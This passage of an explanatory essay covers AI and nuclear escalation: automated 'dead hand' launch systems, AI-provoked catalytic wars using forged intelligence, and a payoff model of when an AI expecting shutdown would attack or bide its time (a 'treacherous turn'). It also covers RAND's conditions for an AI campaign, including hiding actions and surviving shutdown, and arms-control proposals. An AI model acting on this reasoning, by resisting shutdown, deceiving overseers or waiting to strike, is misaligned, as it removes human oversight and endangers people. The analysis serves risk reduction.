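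The MPs' answers matter most for policy but fit the theory least well. Automation is supposed to work by making the threat more believable, but the MPs thought a nuclear attack equally likely in both versions and were still more willing to back down in the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two possible explanations, neither of which requires the MPs to believe that a machine is more likely to fire. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

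The MP result is also fragile. The nine-point difference is a net shift of about ten of the 117 MPs. Because the sample was small, every MP read both versions, in random order, and some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing. The reported p-value is about 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 2 per cent of the time if automation had no effect. Correcting for the three questions tested in the table would raise it to about 0.06.

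The citizens' fear of accidents creates another problem for the theory, because backing down protects NATO less if the machine might fire anyway. If a is the risk that it fires even when NATO backs down, NATO should back down only if q − a is greater than C/D. In the first sample, automation raised q by 12.3 points and a by slightly more, so by this rule it gave people no additional reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could encourage a country to give in. That makes sense if giving in would end the crisis and get the machine switched off sooner, but not if Russia would leave it on to guard its conquest.

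The experiment probably overstates how well such a threat would work, because it told respondents that the system was on, while real intelligence agencies might disagree about that for weeks. The experiment also involved only one country and one imaginary crisis, and a real decision would involve the whole of NATO. But Estonia's NATO membership gave respondents a strong reason to resist, so a threat meant to shield an attack on a country without allies might meet less resistance.

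The researchers expected automation to work against Russia by increasing British support for military spending and nuclear weapons. They found no significant increase in either. Support was already high after an ordinary nuclear threat, so it had little room to rise.

### The case for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin argue that the United States has less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with no warning at all. If an enemy believed it could destroy the American command system before the president responded, it might be tempted to try.

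They consider four remedies. The United States could put its land-based missiles on roads and railways so that more would survive, adopt a policy of pre-emptive attack, or station missiles close to its enemies to put those countries under the same pressure and push them towards arms control. The fourth option is an AI system that detects an attack, selects a response that the president has already approved, and orders it. They wrote in 2019 that choosing among these options was not their main concern.

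Five years later, they argued more firmly for the automatic system in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best matched the attack under way. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy, which would satisfy the first condition for a believable threat. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and people would intervene if the algorithms disagreed.

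There is a good case for the manual mode. Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so they would have no practice before a real attack. Planning in peacetime could help, but it does not require automatic launch. It might even reduce the need for automatic launch, because a prepared president could decide faster.

Requiring the algorithms to agree would reduce random errors, but the system would miss some real attacks. If five algorithms each recognised 95 per cent of attacks, and their errors were independent, all five would recognise only 77 per cent. The system would pass the rest to people, who would then have even less time. Requiring agreement also would not help if every algorithm received the same false data.

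### Objections to an American system

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argues that warning times have not changed much. He points out that Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched by a missile, is harder to track than an ordinary ballistic missile but slower over long distances, so it gives the president more time. The Poseidon underwater drone could hit a port but not a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but he says they have been one for decades. American missile submarines at sea would survive all of these weapons.

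The president could therefore wait and retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike means the enemy has already struck first, but an automatic launch would not stop the incoming missiles either. Both arrangements save American lives only if they deter the attack, so the case for automation depends on whether an enemy would doubt that the submarines would fire.

O'Brien also thinks the system would have its worst data when it most needed good data, because an enemy would deceive American sensors before a war and attack them once fighting began. He contrasts this with Go, a board game that AI has mastered, where both players can always see all the pieces. He would use AI as a decision aid to sort intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect the photographs until January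 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had ended.

An automatic system would launch on a false alarm like the one Petrov rejected. Perimeter at least waited for an explosion, whereas Lowther and McGiffin's system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. Making it wait for an explosion would remove much of this danger, but it would also remove the speed that they want the system for. O'Brien prefers cheaper ways to ensure that a human can still decide, such as mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, and letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if their government has been destroyed.

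Leaders may also refuse to give up the decision to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that many would dislike the loss of control and the risk of escalation, which makes any claim to have activated such a system less believable. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House official Chris McGuire recalls proposing in 2021 that the United States rule out AI decisions to use nuclear weapons. Defense Department officials were puzzled that anyone would want AI to make them. A 2022 American nuclear policy review promised to keep a human "in the loop".

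### When both sides automate

Throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken assumes that the other driver can still swerve. If Russia had set its system to fire when NATO aircraft attacked, and the United States had set its own to fire when Russian missiles appeared, each country would be relying on the other to back down. Neither could do so quickly once an attack or a sensor error had started the sequence.

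A mistaken launch by either system could also set off both arsenals, because the other system would be responding to a real attack. If people controlled one side's weapons, they might recognise a single missile as an error, or hold back even after it hit while they found out whether it was one. An automatic system could do this only if its designers had planned for it, and an enemy that knew about such a delay might find the threat of retaliation less convincing.

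An approaching crisis would add to the danger by giving each side a reason to switch its system on early, before it knows much about what the other intends. The side that commits first leaves the other to choose between yielding and war. If both switch their systems on within the same hour, each may learn of the other's commitment too late to change its own.

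## When the AI itself is the attacker

Nuclear threats work on governments because governments have cities, armies and people to lose. An AI that attacked for its own purposes would have none of these, so it is unclear what anyone could threaten it with.

No AI has launched such an attack, so researchers reason about what a system would need to launch one and what might motivate it. They define an AI's aim as whatever outcome it reliably acts to bring about, and it does not have to hate anyone to attack. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extra resources or freedom from interruption could help a system complete a task that has nothing to do with harming people.

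### What remains of deterrence

To deter an attacker, a defender has to know who it is and be able to destroy something it values. The attacker has to understand the threat and believe that the defender will leave it alone if it holds back.

An AI attacker is easiest to identify when it runs in one company's data centre, where investigators can examine the records of what it did. It is much harder to identify if it has copied itself onto hacked computers in several countries, because the victim may see only an attack coming from machines in a rival state. Even a correct identification may not help, because bombing the computers would mean bombing whichever country they were in, which might be a nuclear power or the victim itself.

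If an AI needs to keep working for years to achieve its aim, people can threaten to destroy its hardware or cut off its electricity, and it would lose everything it would have produced. But an AI that could achieve its aim with a single attack would lose nothing it valued if someone destroyed it afterwards. Spare copies weaken the threat, but they can't run without suitable chips and power, which people could still threaten.

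*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people and an AI bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, where the AI cares only about its own output. People have leverage if the AI needs what they supply or if they could damage it when bargaining fails. Once the AI needs nothing from them, it will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only if the damage they could do, as a share of its maximum output, is larger than the share of resources they need to live as well as before.

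Suppose technology has made resources ten times as productive, so that people need only a tenth of them. People must then be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's potential output. A threat to destroy 20 units is large enough if the AI could produce 100, but too small if the AI grows until it could produce 1,000, because 20 units are then only 2 per cent of its potential output. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that human leverage shrinks like this as AI improves. Losing leverage need not lead to war, since people might accept a peaceful deal that left them poorer. But the model supports the doubt expressed in *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, about whether humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself.

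Language models can understand threats. Those in Payne's tournament discussed their opponents' threats at length, although they rarely backed down. An automated air defence that follows fixed rules cannot weigh a threat, so its owners must rely on being able to switch it off. A system whose objective covers only its current task may understand a threat of punishment next year but still have no reason to act on it.

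The hardest belief to create in an AI may be that it will be better off if it doesn't attack. Developers retire old models when better ones are ready, so a model that behaved perfectly could still expect them to shut it down. Threatening to shut it down for attacking would then do little to deter it. The threat works better on an AI that has good reason to think it will keep running if it cooperates.

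People would have trouble trusting the AI too. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard theory of war, in which two sides fight because they disagree about who would win or because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. He argues that both problems are likely between people and AI because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may grow suddenly. An AI that expects to be much stronger next year cannot convincingly promise to keep this year's terms. This gives people a motive for a preventive attack, which the AI may be able to foresee.

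### What an AI would need to run a campaign

A 2025 RAND study by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

RAND researchers concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too scattered. The fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. But a nuclear war could kill billions of people without causing extinction, and nothing RAND found conflicts with the estimates by Xia and colleagues of that many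 deaths from hunger.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to do to cause extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating without human support. His team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. A campaign that killed millions would be less demanding, but it would face versions of the same obstacles.

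Killing people would rarely help an AI with an ordinary task. It might help if people were keeping the AI from something it needed or were about to switch it off.

To fire a missile, an AI outside the armed forces would need more than technical knowledge. It would have to break into the launch system, which is much harder than breaking into an office network, or persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who operate it. Every helper adds to the risk of exposure. If an AI needed 20 helpers and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them would do so is about 36 per cent. The AI would not need to break in or recruit helpers if a government had already put it in charge of a drone fleet to fight a war of the government's own.

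**Survival against shutdown.** Unlike a single strike, a campaign that lasts for weeks has to continue after people notice it and start cutting off power and network connections. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about persistence in general, that one brief action can have lasting consequences while a long-running process may stay under tight control.

**Power and maintenance without human help.** An AI depends on people to replace failed chips, fix leaking cooling systems and supply power stations with fuel. Mohseni identifies two developments that would end this dependence: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Without them, an AI that started a nuclear war would probably destroy much of its own electricity supply and kill many of the technicians who keep it running.

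This last obstacle makes nuclear war a poor choice for an AI that needs to keep operating and can foresee the consequences, but it offers much less protection against an AI that miscalculates or does not need to survive to achieve its aim.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating such conditions as a universal checklist, because a system with little autonomy can still do great harm through the person using it. Vermeer's statement that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident calls for similar caution, because a war that kills tens of millions could begin with an accident, as the false alarms of the Cold War suggest. According to The Sociable, RAND also reported that an AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it enough access and decision-making power.

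### Provoking a war between two other powers

An AI that could not obtain nuclear weapons might try to deceive two countries into using theirs against each other. This would be a catalytic war, named after a catalyst, which sets off a chemical reaction and is itself unchanged. The main fear about catalytic war during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

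Many strategists thought it unworkable for a third party to provoke a nuclear war between two other states. Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that AI is making this more plausible, because the third party would no longer need a bomb. He is mostly concerned with governments and terrorists that use AI, but an AI acting alone could use the same methods.

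Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, published by the Modern War Institute, describes several scenarios. In one, an attacker hacks two rival states at once and makes each believe that the other did it. One state, convinced that an attack is coming, strikes first, and the other sees the strike as unprovoked. In another, the attacker makes a fake video of one country's commanders planning a surprise attack and leaks it into the AI system that sorts intelligence for the other country. In a third, the attacker floods social media with fake satellite images of mobile missile launchers on the move.

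Simpler deceptions have already fooled governments. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was false, and the incident did not escalate.

Suppose a government in a crisis thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is about to strike, and then obtains a recording of the rival's generals giving the order. If it believes such a recording is 20 times as likely to turn up when an attack is coming as when one is not, its estimate rises to 69 per cent, which could exceed the B/A threshold for striking first. If it allows for forgery and judges the recording only twice as likely, its estimate rises to 18 per cent.

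Suspicion protects a government against fakes, but it also weakens honest reassurance. If a rival's president calls to say that a recording is fake, the call might be fake too. This kind of doubt is one source of *networked instability*, the subject of *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. The paper concludes that cyberattacks that exploit trust in data carry the greatest risk of escalation.

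If the victim cannot tell who attacked, it will probably blame its usual enemy, so the AI has little to fear from retaliation. That enemy cannot easily prove its innocence, especially if doing so would mean opening its secret networks to inspection. Once leaders accept that an AI might act alone, a government that did attack can blame a rogue system. The victim must then risk either letting a guilty state escape or punishing an innocent one. Waiting for better evidence is safest, but a state that relies on launch on warning may think it has no time.

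A deception would still have to withstand checks. Johnson accepts that defensive AI might expose a forgery, or that the accused state might settle the matter through private diplomatic channels. To imitate a missile attack, an AI would have to give satellites and radars consistent false readings. The comparison with a catalyst also fails for any AI that depends on human industry, because the war would damage its own supply of power and hardware. Such an AI would gain more from a crisis that kept two governments busy than from a war, though it might not be able to stop the crisis from becoming a war.

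### An AI that expects to be shut down

An AI could have a motive to strike first, similar to the fear between nuclear powers. People might shut it down because they think it is dangerous, and it might attack because it expects to be shut down.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when attacking would pay. The AI earns one unit of reward for every step of time that it runs. At each step, people shut it down for good with probability h. It also gives the future less weight than the present, counting a reward one step away as worth g, which is slightly less than 1. If it cooperates for as long as it is allowed to run, its expected reward is

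1 / (1 − g(1 − h)).

If it seizes control, it pays a one-off cost, c, and then runs forever. That is worth

g / (1 − g) − c.

With a discount factor g of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward and seizing control is worth 99 − c, where c is the reward lost in the attack. The AI gains by attacking if c is less than about 49.

Saklakov assumes that the attack always succeeds. In a more realistic version, the attack could fail, and the AI would then be shut down. The table shows how likely success must be for an AI to prefer attacking, if g is 0.99 and the attack lowers the AI's payoff by 10.

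| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19% |
| 1% | 50 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 91 | It would not attack even if certain to succeed |

An AI that expects people to shut it down soon has little to lose, so it will attack even when it is unlikely to succeed, while one that sees little risk of shutdown will not attack at all. An AI that gives little weight to the future is also less likely to attack. For example, if it values each period at 0.9 times the one before (g = 0.9) and the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per period, cooperating is worth 9.2, while even a free and certain takeover is worth only 9.

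People face a similar choice. Suppose a successful AI attack would do them 100 units of harm, and switching the system off would do them 1 unit through lost services. By the B/A rule, they should switch it off once they think the chance of an attack is more than 1 per cent. An AI that understands this has reason to expect an early shutdown, and the table shows how that expectation affects its choice. People's fear of an attack and the AI's expectation of a shutdown can reinforce each other.

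*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that people and an AI with unwanted goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting means disabling or destroying the other side. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes an escalation in which the AI resists shutdown to pursue its goal, its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down, and both sides end up as aggressive as they can be.

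This may not be inevitable, because in Saklakov's model an AI in no danger of shutdown would do slightly better by cooperating. But the model leaves out anything else the AI might gain by taking over. If controlling the world's resources doubled its reward, taking over would be worth 198 before costs. Even an AI that nobody threatened would then attack if its chance of success was above 56 per cent. Avoiding shutdown is therefore only one possible motive, and promising not to shut an AI down would not remove the others.

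The model is also misleading about timing. Nothing in it changes, so the AI's only choice is to attack now or never. A real AI might be growing stronger. For the middle row of the table, if the AI's chance of success is 60 per cent today and will be 90 per cent in ten steps, attacking now is worth about 49, cooperating for good about 50, and cooperating for ten steps before attacking about 74. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term "treacherous turn" for when a system that seems to share its developers' aims during training shows different priorities once it is capable enough. Years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that an AI that is growing stronger will not attack later.

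Several changes could reduce the incentive to attack:

- Developers could make shutdown less final, for example by storing a model so that they could run it again. An AI that believed them would have less to lose by complying.
- They could build systems for short tasks, with no stake in what happens afterwards.
- They could try to build systems that do not treat shutdown as a loss. Mohseni cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, who argues that a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences, but is uncertain what they are, will let people control it.
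- Governments could give AIs some legal rights. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to own property and make contracts would allow AIs and people to trade repeatedly, so that each had something to lose by fighting.
- Governments could also cap improvements in AI capabilities. Goldstein proposes this, along with better measurement of those capabilities, so that neither side has to fear a sudden shift in power.

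Each has a weakness. An AI may not believe a promise that its developers could break. Limiting AIs to short tasks makes them less useful to customers, who increasingly want them to do long projects. Nobody knows how to confirm that a system has the aims its developers intended. Salib and Goldstein themselves set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and so may have little reason to keep trading with them.

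AI might make some trust problems easier to solve. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that an AI could prove its intentions by letting the other side inspect a copy of it, which no human leader can do. This would work best between two AIs, because people do not yet understand AI systems' internals well enough to interpret them. The same article warns that AIs able to bind themselves might commit to demands that turn out to be incompatible, much like two governments that each switch on an automatic launch system.

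### The sceptics' case

The simplest objection is that nobody will give an AI the power to start a nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an elected leader who proposed this would quickly lose office, because only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Dictators are even less willing to share such decisions. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch.

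This is a good reason to think that an AI would not receive launch authority. It does not rule out a catalytic war, in which people decide to fire but the AI controls what they believe. A leader's control over the decision offers no protection if all the information the leader sees is false.

RAND researchers who studied how AI might cause a major war judged it unlikely to do so directly. They expect the usual restraints to hold: leaders generally try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit mistakes. All of these would help against a deceptive AI, because leaders who want to avoid war will look for reasons to doubt its evidence. But nuclear deterrence restrains only the two governments involved, so it would not discourage the AI from trying again.

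Others doubt that an AI would choose to fight at all. A comment on the forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* gives the economic argument that war is usually more wasteful and riskier than trade, so rational parties who can communicate will compromise. Goldstein starts from the same theory, which also explains why wars still happen. The comment's argument requires both sides to have adequate information, and he expects they won't.

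Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, adds that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. This seems right for an AI with modest aims. But an AI that wanted ever more land, energy and materials would still compete with people for them, and would lose less by fighting than one that depended on human workers.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, calls any estimate of the odds of an AI catastrophe a wild guess, but thinks such a catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, puts the odds at 99.99 per cent. Estimates that far apart give a government almost nothing to plan with, and some refer to extinction while others refer to a loss of control.

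In 2026, AI developers reported several incidents in which their agents did things they were not authorised to do. These incidents are evidence that an AI will not always stay within its instructions, but they fall far short of a military campaign. None is known to have involved military weapons or an attempt to kill people, and the agents depended on computers that people powered and maintained. To operate without those people, an AI would need robots that could repair data centres, run power stations and make chips, and those robots would be much harder to hide than a computer program.

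## Agreements and controls that could lower the risk

None of the agreements governments are discussing covers every route to an AI-driven war. For example, a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches could prevent an automatic launch, but it would not stop two navies' automated defences from firing on each other.

### The promise to keep a human in control

At a meeting in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists such commitments by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states.

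| State | Where it said so | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | Will "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia | Report to the same conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) |
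| China | White paper, November 2025 | It is essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| France | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 | Will "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
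| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports "retaining meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

The list has nothing from Israel or North Korea. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to control them in a particular way. A 2022 North Korean law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system, though a standing order to officers might satisfy the law without an automated launch system.

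The differences in wording could matter because Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could give detection, assessment and planning to AI and still honour that commitment. The joint French, British and American wording also covers the work of informing the decision. Biden and Xi's narrower wording might even allow Lowther and McGiffin's "dead hand", because its supporters could say that a human had decided when the president chose the response in advance and switched the system on.

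States have not agreed on definitions of "human in the loop" or "meaningful human control", and SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what they mean by either term. Pakistan uses "meaningful human control", but Russia opposes putting it into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control.

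Christopher Ford, a former senior arms-control official at the US State Department, calls the Biden-Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026). He thinks launching nuclear weapons is the last decision leaders would hand to a computer. His main exception is Perimeter, which he believes Russia still operates. If he is right, the promise forbids something few governments wanted to do. It may still be worth having, because a future leader who did want to automate would have to either break it publicly or hide the system from the adversaries it was meant to deter.

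### What the person is approving

A person "in the loop" has to select and approve each target before a weapon fires. A person "on the loop" can stop the machine, but it will fire if they do nothing. In nuclear forces, people in the loop have historically checked the information from the warning and communication systems, dealt with faults, and made the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*.

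AI could take over most of the first of these jobs and still leave the last to a person. An officer who saw only the software's combined assessment could still reject a warning, but would not have the separate satellite and radar evidence that Petrov had. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission and helped it to interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This use of AI is compatible with every promise in the table, at least as governments currently interpret them.

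Ford describes how approval can become a formality. According to one report he cites, a Maven user could sign off on 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without the system, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Another describes users clicking "Accept. Accept. Accept." Ford says he cannot judge from outside whether these people were rubber-stamping or had become better at targeting. A nuclear decision would not involve repeated approvals at this rate, so boredom is a smaller danger there than automation bias or lack of time.

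The options a leader is shown can also steer the decision. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), by the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, warns that algorithms could give commanders menus that leave out more creative solutions. A president who sees three ways to retaliate, ranked by expected deaths, may not think to ask about waiting for the radars or calling the other side.

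Kimball wants the nuclear powers to make their promises a formal and ideally binding commitment. He also suggests technical talks about automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Firebreaks could stop a machine from acting alone, but a person could still approve a mistaken action.

To address that problem more directly, he also proposes that states give up postures that depend on prompt nuclear retaliation, so that leaders could wait for proof of an attack. The states with the most vulnerable forces would find this hardest to accept.

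### Rules for incidents, and someone to call

Confidence-building measures are steps such as notices, meetings and shared rules that help rivals understand each other's forces without limiting those forces. They are suited to preventing accidental and inadvertent escalation because both sides want to avoid it.

The broadest agreement on military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Horowitz counts sixty endorsing countries, including, according to War on the Rocks, states in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America as well as American allies. They make a non-binding commitment to test their systems, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These practices would make the first error in a crisis less likely. But China and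 Russia stayed out when the declaration was launched, so it does little to reduce the risk from the clashes that could most easily become nuclear.

Horowitz also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which gave American and Soviet ships rules for manoeuvring and signalling near each other. The new agreement would create a forum where states share information about where and how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

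Something like this might have prevented the imaginary clash between North and South over a fishing net. South could have told North that its unmanned boats sometimes swerve, and the two navies could have agreed how far the boats should stay from warships and what signal would mean a malfunction. They would have had to do this beforehand, because a phone call would probably have come too late to stop a ten-minute exchange. Hotlines are more useful in a crisis that lasts hours, or for preventing a second exchange.

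The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also promised a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the planned channel to deal mostly with non-military accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, gave the example of an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach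 both leaders.

The channel could therefore help most against a catalytic war. If an AI escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, the US government could warn China's leaders before they concluded that it was responsible. They might suspect a cover story, but a warning that arrived before they discovered the attack, with records that Chinese engineers could check, would be more convincing than an excuse made afterwards.

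Progress by late November was modest. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The article does not mention any session of the new dialogue.

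Bessent's version goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional war, but it seems easy to satisfy. The 2026 campaign against Iran would have met this standard from the start because it involved thousands of people, including the officers who approved the targets. The standard also might not apply to an automated exchange of fire between two ships until the fighting had escalated into a "major" operation.

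### The UN talks and the end of New START

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The UN secretary-general wanted them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Instead, at a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, they gave government experts a mandate to spend two years drawing up an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

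Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the final text says "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

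The International Committee of the Red Cross wants the eventual rules to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Such a ban would address drone swarms that hunt people, but it might not cover Maven, because an officer approves its targets. It would not bind a state that refused to join, although it might make it harder for that state to find components and customers. These talks have also paid less attention to nuclear risks.

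New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Kimball fears that both arsenals could now grow for the first time in decades.

The treaty did not cover AI, but its end could affect how much governments fear AI-aided counterforce strikes. A state that no longer knows how many warheads its rival has deployed may assume the worst and rely more on rapid warning and launch. Larger arsenals could also reduce that fear if they made governments more confident that their own forces would survive. The loss of inspections is more clearly harmful, because better information about a rival's forces helps a government that wants to avoid war whether arsenals grow or shrink.

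Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first meeting of its kind. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that Trump talked about reducing the number of nuclear weapons and that Xi repeated that nobody could win a nuclear war. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) found no detailed agreement or specific steps to carry out the pledges.

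### Limits set by the buyer and the supplier

A government can restrict its own weapons without a treaty. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, permits them but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This need not mean that a person approves each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

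That review makes it more likely that someone will find a dangerous flaw. But the directive exempts some crew-supervised defences, including those that protect a ship from a sudden or very large missile attack. The exemption makes sense when a crew has so little time to react, but the systems most likely to meet a rival's automated weapons at sea can therefore avoid the extra review.

Suppliers can also limit how their models are used. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon said it did not want to do either, but insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic would not agree, the Pentagon moved to drop the company.

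The two positions were further apart than they sound, because no treaty bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. "All lawful purposes" would therefore include any autonomous weapon that complied with the ordinary laws of war. The Pentagon's strongest argument is that an elected government should decide how to defend the country and cannot plan a war around software whose maker might object to how it is used. Anthropic's strongest argument is that a model's maker knows more than its buyer about how often it fails.

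A single supplier's refusal offers limited protection, because the armed forces can buy from a competitor or build their own model. A refusal by all the leading developers would offer more. Even then, a ban on fully autonomous use would not have kept Claude out of the Iran campaign, because officers gave approval.

### What an inspector could see

Nuclear inspectors can use physical measurements to check compliance with a treaty. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes this example and points out that nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers can examine a neural network's internal workings, but their methods do not yet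 give evidence that all experts would accept.

Suppose an inspector boards an unmanned boat to check that it cannot fire without an operator's approval. She might read the source code, find the approval step and watch it work in a test. She could also record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with a new one on her next visit. The comparison would show whether the program was the same on both days, but not what ran in between or how the program would behave in untested situations. The owner might refuse to show her the code, because a rival that knew how the boat recognised targets could learn to fool it.

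Counting weapons works better than checking software settings because hardware takes time to change. If a navy secretly adds forbidden missiles to ten of its 100 boats, an inspector who picks ten boats at random has about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If the forbidden feature is a software setting, the navy can switch it off on all 100 boats before the inspector arrives and back on afterwards, and the chance of finding it drops to nearly zero.

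Other evidence is harder to alter quickly:

- **Procedures.** A state could show its rules for who approves an attack, and let foreign officers question the people who apply them.
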